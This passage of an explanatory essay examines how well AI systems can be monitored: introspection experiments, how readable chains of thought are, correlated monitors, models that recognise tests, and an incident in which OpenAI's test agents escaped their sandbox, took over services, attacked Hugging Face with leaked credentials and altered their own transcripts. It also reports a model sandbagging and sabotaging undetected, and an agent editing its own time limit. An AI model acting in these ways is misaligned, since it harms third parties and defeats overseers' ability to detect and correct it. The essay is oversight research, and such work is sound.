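A model processes text in layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought into its processing and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered. An answer counted as a success only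 if the model reported an injection before using the word and then named the right concept. If the model had already used the word, it might have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often reported injections that hadn't occurred. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its reports.

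This kind of monitor is fragile because a change has to be large enough for the model to notice but not so large that it disables the model's ability to report it. Opus 4.1 usually missed concepts that were injected weakly. Very strong injections took over the answer, so that injecting "vegetables" made the model remark that fruit and vegetables were good for it. In another trial, the model denied noticing anything and then mentioned a calm ocean, which was the injected concept.

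The absence of false alarms in 100 trials is also only limited reassurance. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$), and where tampering is rare, a 3% rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Real tampering would also come unannounced, and when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

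In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two models with published weights, using 821 concepts. These models also detected many of the injections and raised no false alarms in 80 control trials. But they often named the wrong concept and tended to fall back on common words such as "apple", so an operator would often learn that something was wrong without learning what it was.

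*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and examines what that detection involves. A model may represent its own state, or it may just react to an irregularity and then report it. Either ability would be useful in a monitor. But a monitor that detects only irregularities needs a normal state for comparison, and it might miss a lasting change that affected all of the model's processing.

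Models can register an injected concept without reporting it. Lederman and Mahowald found that in many trials where the models answered no, the odds of a yes rose to between 10 and 1,000 times their normal level in the middle layers before later layers suppressed them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also finds that the signal weakens in the final layers. It cites an experiment in which removing a model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained a model for the task and reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms. The model named the right concept 71.2% of the time. Detection can therefore exceed 20%, but a model that has learned to detect injected concepts may be no better at detecting a goal it picked up in training.

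Retraining is a more realistic kind of change, and it also alters the part of the model that answers questions. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Models trained to choose risky gambles then described themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. Some could also report that they had a backdoor, though they couldn't normally state the cue that triggered it.

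It is encouraging that these models could report how they had changed, but nobody had trained them to hide anything. A model with a goal that its operators would object to might answer differently, and Lindsey warns that better introspection could make a model better at deception. An operator should take a model's admission seriously but give its denial very little weight.

### Reading the model's reasoning

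Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps give a monitor some view of how the model reaches its answer. The model uses its earlier steps to produce later ones, much as a person doing long multiplication on paper relies on the figures already written down. A plan for solving a hard problem is therefore likely to appear in the text before the model acts on it, but the model may not need to write down the important step when the problem is easy.

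The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were very open in their reasoning. One of them, considering whether to use a leaked credential, wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI judges that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible when agents write so plainly. But OpenAI made this judgment after studying the incident and tuning its review methods to the kinds of behaviour involved, and it doesn't mention how many false alarms the monitors raise.

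Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward a model for its result. If they also penalise reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the training rewards both equally. A model might also learn to reach the result with less writing, or to write in a shorthand that others can't follow. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, signed a 2025 paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

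OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which says OpenAI's tests found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed a sabotage task undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

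Forkast, a trade publication, reports that a measure of how well a model can control its reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It attributes Astra's less readable reasoning to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. If that is right, Astra does more of its work between written words, where no one can read it. OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause.

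Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. In other tests, Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, but this could mean either that it misbehaved less or that the monitor caught less of its misbehaviour. Suppose the older model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of the cases, producing 18 flags. If the new model gets nine flags, it may have misbehaved ten times with the monitor still catching 90% of cases, or 20 times with the monitor catching only 45%. To tell these apart, OpenAI needs checks that don't depend on what the model writes.

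OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all external uses of Astra that give the model tools, although each transcript may now be less informative than before.

### Monitors built from similar models

Most monitors of written reasoning are language models, because people can't read that much text. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

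An organisation can add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses a share $m$ of the harmful actions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, they both miss a share

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and 1% of harmful actions get past both. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 5.5% do. If the monitors miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses.

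*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are. The measure adjusted for the fact that two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. The study found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. This is worrying if the judge is meant to notice when one of those models goes wrong.

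More capable monitors can therefore make a worse pair. Two monitors that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.8, let about 4.1% of harmful actions through. Two weaker ones that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.2, let through only 2.8%. (These correlations are invented. Goel and colleagues measured errors on benchmark questions, and monitors that look for sabotage might have more or less in common.)

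The Hugging Face attack roughly illustrates how far similar models fail together, since the agents were copies of a very small number of models. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. But some refused on ethical grounds, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Similar models in similar circumstances don't always fail together, although an organisation would be unwise to rely on the ones that refuse.

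### Models that recognise a test

Test results can mislead developers if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in their October 2025 update that a small number of studies had recorded this. Some models produced outputs that misled evaluators about the models' abilities or the aims of their training. Most of the evidence came from laboratory settings.

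*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use. Given one transcript of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Developers have released much more capable models since, so these figures are probably out of date.

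Tests can miss misbehaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. Auditors who examined 300 test runs would find no misbehaviour about 55% of the time, compared with 5% if the model never recognised a test. Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling real work instead, as long as the model can't tell which work they will examine.

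The agents in the Hugging Face incident went wrong in nearly the opposite way, because they expected a check that didn't exist. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and prove it by retrieving hidden data called a "flag". Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

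Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag without doing the task. They had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. Many continued to attack Hugging Face to satisfy the check they expected, but this did not improve their scores.

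The agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally receive. The two findings may concern different records. Neither document reconciles them, since Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm its claims. Until somebody does, outsiders can't be sure how far a monitor could have trusted those transcripts.

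### Will monitoring become harder?

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how oversight of AI is likely to change. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It covers five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. For each, it identifies what current oversight depends on, how that could deteriorate, and what developers could do to preserve it.

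The interview study concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. Its evidence is mostly opinion, and people who work on oversight may be quicker than others to see threats to it, but the Astra results support its conclusion about written reasoning. Self-reports may be an exception to this erosion, because the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments detected injections best, though still poorly.

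Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in how well people can oversee their models, design models so that oversight remains possible, and invest in new techniques as a fallback. The design advice is most useful before reasoning that people can't read becomes entrenched in developers' products. Meanwhile, outside testers can look for weaknesses in developers' existing monitors. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026 and found several weaknesses that were previously unknown. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement.

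### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring its models' written reasoning before July 2026. The monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests to measure the most its models could do. Safeguards that block dangerous actions would have interfered with that measurement, but OpenAI could still have used a monitor that only reads the models' reasoning.

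The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions through a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's account gives a fairly complete picture of who noticed.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team observed both in late May |
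| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security tool detected network scanning. Staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Created a new message board, regained internet access and shared leaked Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's report records no alarm |
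| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face caught and contained the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool flagged unusual account activity. Staff investigated and linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. People at OpenAI saw the first signs about two weeks after the first message, and the attack on Hugging Face began more than six weeks after that. The staff who handled the June alarm knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about it, or at least didn't know what it meant. $D$, the time until somebody detects a problem, therefore depends here on whose detection counts. A few employees detected the problem in May, but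 the company as a whole didn't until 20 July.

The alarms that did sound came from ordinary security tools, which responded to side effects such as network scanning. Like the watchdog timer, these tools work without interpreting an agent's reasoning, but they detect only certain symptoms. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face because the agents later carried out a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alarm on 19 July.

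Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face knew that somebody had stolen its credentials, and OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. When the companies compared notes on 20 July, two of the credentials matched. Each company needed the other's information to make the match. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack even if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

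The repair in early July fixed the service but not the models. When the staff rebuilt the service, they also wiped the message board, without realising its importance. Within days, agents created another one by a different method. Their model had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and serious unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common over one of the training runs behind this model. These trends might have served as an early warning if somebody had been measuring them. But OpenAI gives no comparison with harmless training runs, where the same trends might also appear, so treating them as a warning sign risks the prosecutor's fallacy.

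OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test in June. But it depends on false alarms being rare. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests that began on 8 July. If one agent in 1,000 set off a severe false alarm, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, and staff would have 30 minutes to investigate each one.

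## Can a society that relies on AI notice how AI is changing it?

OpenAI's rule about severe alarms assumes that the staff who investigate them know what an agent should be doing and still regard an unauthorised action as serious. When AI affects a whole society, the monitors are doctors, journalists, voters, courts and regulators, who are themselves part of that society. AI may change their values, their skills and the institutions they work in as it changes the rest of society.

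### When a technology changes the standards for judging it

Collingridge assumed that people would recognise a harm once it had happened. Nobody in 1908 foresaw lead poisoning from petrol, but people who later learned about it agreed that it was bad. Many effects of technology don't produce that agreement. Swierstra, a philosopher at Maastricht University, calls an effect "hard" if people can measure it, agree that it is harmful and trace it directly to the technology, as they can with an explosion or a polluted river. A "soft" effect fails at least one of these tests. For example, some people worry that Facebook has made friendship shallower, but nobody can easily measure this or say how much of it users caused themselves. Officials and companies tend to leave soft effects to private choice, so nobody is held responsible for them.

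The contraceptive pill shows why soft effects are difficult to judge. It was deeply suspect by the dominant standards of the 1950s because it let women ignore the rules about chastity without risking an unplanned pregnancy. Pessimists correctly predicted that women would abandon those rules. But the pill also helped to change sexual morality, and many people now see women's rejection of those rules as liberation, although their parents saw it as decay.

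Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek describe a moral version of the Collingridge dilemma in *Ethics from Within* (2019). While a technology is new, people have values to judge it by but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology may have changed those values. Better forecasts don't solve this problem, which arose with the contraceptive pill even though its critics forecast its effects well. Suppose somebody today correctly predicts that most people in 2046 will confide in chatbots more than in friends. She still doesn't know whether to try to prevent it. If she waits and asks the people of 2046, those who grew up with chatbots will answer by standards that the chatbots helped to form.

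She could write down today's values before they change, but Swierstra gives a reason the record would be incomplete. He sometimes asks students to list the norms they follow in his class. They mention arriving on time and switching off their phones, norms that people often break. They follow many others without noticing, because nothing has yet conflicted with those norms. A new technology may be the first thing to make people aware of a norm, and by then the technology has already begun to disturb it.

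### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

Kudina and Verbeek therefore looked for values that were just beginning to shift. They examined online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, to find out what people meant by privacy. Google began selling the device to early testers in 2013, and it worried people who had never met anyone wearing it.

They found people expressing new meanings of privacy, a process they call "morality in the making". Glass may have this effect because someone wearing it could film while appearing only to listen, whereas someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up. A person who had thought of privacy as control over her documents might begin to think of it as being able to talk without wondering whether the other person is recording.

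Kudina and Verbeek propose a modest way to anticipate value change, which is to study what people say as a technology enters public life. Researchers who do this don't have to predict morals far in the future or wait for new ones to settle. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, lists their approach in an article on responsible design in the journal Prometheus, alongside "technomoral scenarios", which are stories about how a technology and people's morals might change together.

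The method has limits as a monitor. People who discuss gadgets online aren't a cross-section of society, and a study of meanings doesn't show how many people share them. Google stopped selling the consumer version in 2015, so nobody found out whether the new ideas of privacy would have lasted once millions of people wore the glasses. People could also see Glass and react to it, but loan applicants can't see a bank's AI model ranking their applications, so there may be no public discussion to study.

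### Can people criticise values that a technology has changed?

If values change along with technology, people seem to have no fixed standard for judging a change bad. They would approve of any technology that changed their values thoroughly enough, and its supporters could then cite that approval in its favour.

van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, offer the materials for a reply. They draw on John Dewey, an American philosopher who thought of values much as a scientist thinks of hypotheses. On their account, values are tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. People try them out in a new situation, and may reinterpret or replace them if they don't help. A value can therefore be open to criticism without being eternal. Someone who doubts her society's new idea of privacy can examine it in the light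 of what she believes about fairness and friendship, because a technology rarely changes all of a person's values at once.

This shows that criticism remains possible, but not that anyone will engage in it. Dewey held that people start to inquire when a situation unsettles them. If a value shifts too slowly to unsettle anyone, people may never examine it.

How people came to approve of a change also matters. Women who used the pill could compare their lives with those of their mothers, and they argued about the difference for years. If employees accept constant surveillance by AI because every employer in their field uses it, their acceptance is poor evidence that the surveillance is good for them. Swierstra recommends an open, learning attitude that avoids both relativism and belief in fixed moral foundations. People can learn this way only while they can compare the new arrangement with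 something else.

### Losing the skill to check

People also need skill to judge whether AI is working well, and they keep skills by using them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant because they consider human operators unreliable, and then ask those operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators who seldom control the plant by hand get worse at it. When they have to take over, conditions are probably unusual and demand more skill than before.

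The first operators of an automated plant can manage because they once did the work themselves, but later operators never get that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator, may require the greatest investment in training operators. She also noticed that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly and a controller keeps opening a valve to maintain the pressure, the operator sees normal pressure until the valve can't open any further.

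Researchers have since measured a possible loss of skill among doctors who use AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before and the three months after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

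The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. The two groups had different patients, and the centres were busier in the second period, so tired doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but paid less attention when the AI was off, and the study can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show what happens to trainees who use AI from the start.

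The researchers could find the drop only because doctors still examined some patients without AI. If the centres had used AI for everyone, it could have hidden a decline in the doctors' own performance, much as the automatic controllers Bainbridge described hide a fault.

A person can also keep a skill but fail to use it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots trusted an automated system that had made a mistake. Their error rate was around 55%, even though the information to catch the mistake was available. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

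### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Someone who reviews an agent's work has more to check than a doctor who looks at an AI's marks on a screen, because the agent also chooses how to do the task. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex by giving them ordinary tasks, like running an analysis or producing a plot, and then examining the results and logs. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

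Passi and Singh also describe an earlier case involving a system for automating scientific research, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who read only the finished result might not have known that the experiments had exceeded the limit.

For Passi and Singh, a reviewer needs to understand what an agent can do, observe what it is doing and have real control over it before she can intervene in time. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If an agent makes errors in a share $\epsilon$ of its tasks and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of them, the share of tasks with an uncaught error is

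$$\epsilon(1-c)$$

With an agent that errs in 10% of tasks and a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors, 1% of tasks end with an uncaught error. Suppose a better agent errs in only 2% of tasks, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 40%. Uncaught errors then rise slightly, to 1.2%, although the agent has become five times as reliable. (These numbers are invented. Passi and Singh's fieldwork can explain how review goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how often.)

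Adding a reviewer can make matters worse. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that people can introduce new mistakes and biases when they override an AI system. Badly designed oversight can also make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. For example, a radiologist might correct individual reports while developers look for trends across thousands of them and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Using several layers makes sense for detecting loss of skill, since a doctor would struggle to notice her own detection rate falling by six points, but her hospital could calculate it.

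### Institutions that depend on what they oversee

An institution can compensate for its members' weaknesses only if it keeps working properly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, with catastrophic results. This could happen without any single dramatic advance in AI or any AI system trying to seize power.

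"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people have influence beyond their votes because companies have always needed workers and customers, and governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. If AI does more of the work, companies and governments can neglect people's interests with fewer consequences. Competition also pushes them to hand over more decisions to AI, because an organisation that waits for slower human judgement may fall behind. Losing influence in one area can then weaken people in another, as those with less economic power find it harder to influence politics. Making each AI system obey its designers wouldn't prevent this, since the designers face the same competition.

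The institutions that should notice the problem are under similar pressure. A newspaper may save money by letting AI select its stories, and an agency may use AI to read the reports of the companies it regulates. Each decision can be reasonable by itself. But if both use similar models, they may overlook the same thing, and neither will have staff who do the work without AI. Regulators can also depend on the industry for knowledge. The World Economic Forum's article points out that the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

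*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios commonly assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose income or status often resist while they can still vote and strike, and the pauses of 2026 show that AI development can stop at least briefly. A defender of the argument could answer that people resist most effectively when they recognise a common cause, which is difficult when the losses are small and spread across many fields.

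Another objection is that AI could help people notice how it is changing society. An honest assistant could read far more legislation than a voter can and warn her that a proposed law would weaken her influence. This would help a great deal if people asked about such effects and acted together on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would give institutions more time to respond.

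Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms but don't show how strong each one is. People who accept their argument also shouldn't treat a lack of alarm as confirmation. If they count an alarmed regulator as evidence of disempowerment, and a calm regulator as evidence that it has already lost its independence, no observation could count against the argument.

### A model of losing control over AI development

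EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a mathematical model of a narrower problem. The model covers the work of building new AI systems but not the rest of society. Some of this work is cooperative, meaning it helps people oversee and correct later systems. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to produce uncooperative successors.

Let $q$ be the uncooperative share of the AI work. A fraction $k$ of cooperative work, which EleutherAI calls leakage, accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and uncooperative work reproduces itself. Developers fix a fraction $f$ of both. Once AI does nearly all the work, uncooperative output is therefore

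$$(1-f)\,[\,k(1-q)+q\,]$$

as a share of output before filters discard anything. The fraction that developers fix is

$$f=\frac{s}{b+s+e}$$

where $s$ stands for the known problems that they have fixed, $b$ for known problems that they haven't fixed, and $e$ for everything that lets misbehaviour escape detection. As $q$ rises, uncooperative systems add to $e$ and fewer cooperative ones work on monitoring. Both changes lower $f$, which makes $q$ rise further.

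At EleutherAI's central values, $q$ starts at 5% and $f$ at about 28%. If $f$ stayed there, $q$ would settle at about 16%, but with the feedback it settles at about 25%. By then, developers observe only about a third of the misbehaviour, compared with half at the start. The rate they observe has a little more than tripled, from 2.5% to about 8%, while the true rate has risen fivefold. The monitor still detects the change but understates it, because the change has made the monitor less effective.

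With other values, uncooperative work either settles at a low level or takes over almost completely, regardless of its initial share. To keep its share below 10%, EleutherAI's somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk, developers would have to roughly triple their monitoring effort or fix known problems about six times as fast. Faster fixing alone can't bring the share much below 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have observed.

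These results depend on values with very different kinds of support:

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that developers observe | 2.5% | Rates from OpenAI's monitoring of real use and Google DeepMind's simulated tasks |
| Share of all misbehaviour that they observe | 50% | A judgement from loosely related studies, with a range of 30–90% |
| Time to halve a known kind of misbehaviour | 4 months | Scores in Anthropic's own tests |
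| Leakage | 6.2% | A calculation that assumes today's level is stable and that AI leaks as much as people do |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work, relative to cooperative | 1 | An assumption |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | An assumption |

The model's most important assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the share of uncooperative systems would end up at about 1.5%. The model also omits responses that matter once that share is large, such as companies moving money into safety or uncooperative systems fighting the others. It is therefore more useful for showing how a monitor can deteriorate than for predicting how much it will.

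EleutherAI also examined whether observed misbehaviour could serve as an early warning. It ran the model with many combinations of values, and 35% of them had a good outcome, meaning that the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. At the point where AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, the chance of a good outcome rose to 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today, and fell to 29% if it was higher. An alarm set at today's level would therefore sound in nearly nine-tenths of the bad cases, but also in about two-thirds of the good ones. Observed misbehaviour is more informative at five times that amount of AI work, when the chances are 79% and 22%.

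EleutherAI found that every good path in its sample had a bad counterpart whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. A rising rate is a reason to investigate, but a low rate isn't enough to conclude that all is well.

### What an affected society could still measure

People whose values and skills have changed can still use measurements that don't depend on the judgement that changed. For example, a hospital can ask its doctors to read the same set of old scans every year without AI. A tax office can switch off its AI for a day and record how much work its staff complete.

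Other indicators are as ambiguous as the drop in flags for Astra. If officials overturn fewer of an AI system's decisions than they used to, the system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped looking for errors. Their manager can test the officials by planting decisions she knows are wrong. If they used to catch 80 of every 100 planted errors and now catch 40, they have become worse at checking, whether or not the system has improved.

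To measure human influence, statisticians can track the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. Researchers can also count how often a complaint, a vote or a court ruling changes what an AI system does, as a Dutch ruling on welfare fraud detection did in 2020. These figures let people notice a change and argue about it, but they don't show whether the change is good.

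Historical records are useful because AI can't change how the people who made them thought. They provide a fixed baseline for judging how society has changed, as in the earlier example of slow drift. EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve old AI models along with their tests and a sample of their work. In Anthropic's published results, newer tests tend to find more misbehaviour in the same old model, which gives some idea of what the earlier tests missed. Developers can also run an old test on a new model to judge it by the same standard as earlier models.

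Records of people's values are harder to use, because later readers may understand a word such as "privacy" differently from the people who wrote it. Records made during the change can help. Van de Poel, Philip Nickel and Olya Kudina examine the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and the definition of brain death, and argue that moral uncertainty helps explain why new technologies disrupt morality. Once a society has settled a moral question, people easily forget that they were ever unsure. The online arguments about Google Glass record that uncertainty and the reasons people gave on each side.

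Groups that use AI less provide another comparison. Say that doctors' average score on an unaided test falls from 80 to 70 in hospitals that adopt AI, and from 78 to 75 in hospitals that don't. Whatever caused the three-point fall in the second group probably affected the first group too, so the estimated effect of AI is

$$(70-80)-(75-78)=-7$$

Comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't assumes that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Hospitals that reject AI may differ in other ways. They may also hire doctors who trained with it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The assumption is even weaker for values, since a community's existing values may be why it avoids AI.

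AI use still varies enough between and within countries for researchers to make many such comparisons. They will have fewer opportunities as adoption spreads, unless some organisations deliberately keep part of their work free of AI, as the Polish centres did with some of their colonoscopies.

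## Where should monitors stand, and how often should they check?

Most remedies for the weaknesses of embedded monitors give people a standard of comparison that the AI system can't change, as the Polish centres' unaided colonoscopies did. Other remedies hold the system back until people have made the comparison.

### Spacing the checks

Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for any point where reference information or an authorised human judgement enters an AI system. For example, someone might look up a cited paper in a library catalogue, or an official might sign off a decision. They propose anchors in response to Proposition 1, because a monitor that can't use the internal record to tell two runs apart needs something from outside that record.

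An anchor doesn't always have to operate while the system runs. If a machine can verify every output, as when a program checks a mathematical proof, people mainly need to check beforehand that it verifies the right thing. For a system that recommends films, auditors can check a sample of the recommendations. An agent on a long task needs checks along the way, because an early error can spoil all the later work that depends on it.

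To work out how far apart these checks can be, divide the task into units, such as one round of editing, testing and retrying by a coding agent. Let $p$ be the lowest probability that a unit is correct, given that all the earlier ones were. A run of $L$ units is then entirely correct with probability at least $p^L$. The designer chooses a target $\tau$, the lowest acceptable chance of reaching the next check without an error, and requires $p^L \ge \tau$. Taking logarithms gives $L \ln p \ge \ln \tau$. Because $\ln p$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the longest interval that meets the target is

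$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction is 13.5, so the agent can complete 13 units between checks.

| Reliability of each unit, $p$ | Target, $\tau$ | Longest interval, $L^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 3 |

A target of 0.5 is not demanding. It leaves the agent with little better than an even chance of reaching each check without an error, so the scheme relies heavily on the checks themselves. Suppose that each check finds and repairs an existing error with probability $q = 0.99$, and never spoils correct work. The agent reaches the check without an error at least 51.3% of the time ($0.95^{13}$), and the check repairs 99% of the remaining cases. The probability that the work is correct afterwards is therefore at least

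$$0.5133 + 0.4867 \times 0.99 \approx 0.9951$$

A task of 100 units needs eight checks, including one at the end. The chance that at least one of them leaves an error in place is at most $1 - 0.9951^8$, or about 3.8%. This bound doesn't require errors in different units to be independent, but it assumes that $p$ holds whatever the agent did earlier in the task and that $q$ holds at every check. Li and colleagues stress that an organisation can establish these values only by measuring them in its own deployment.

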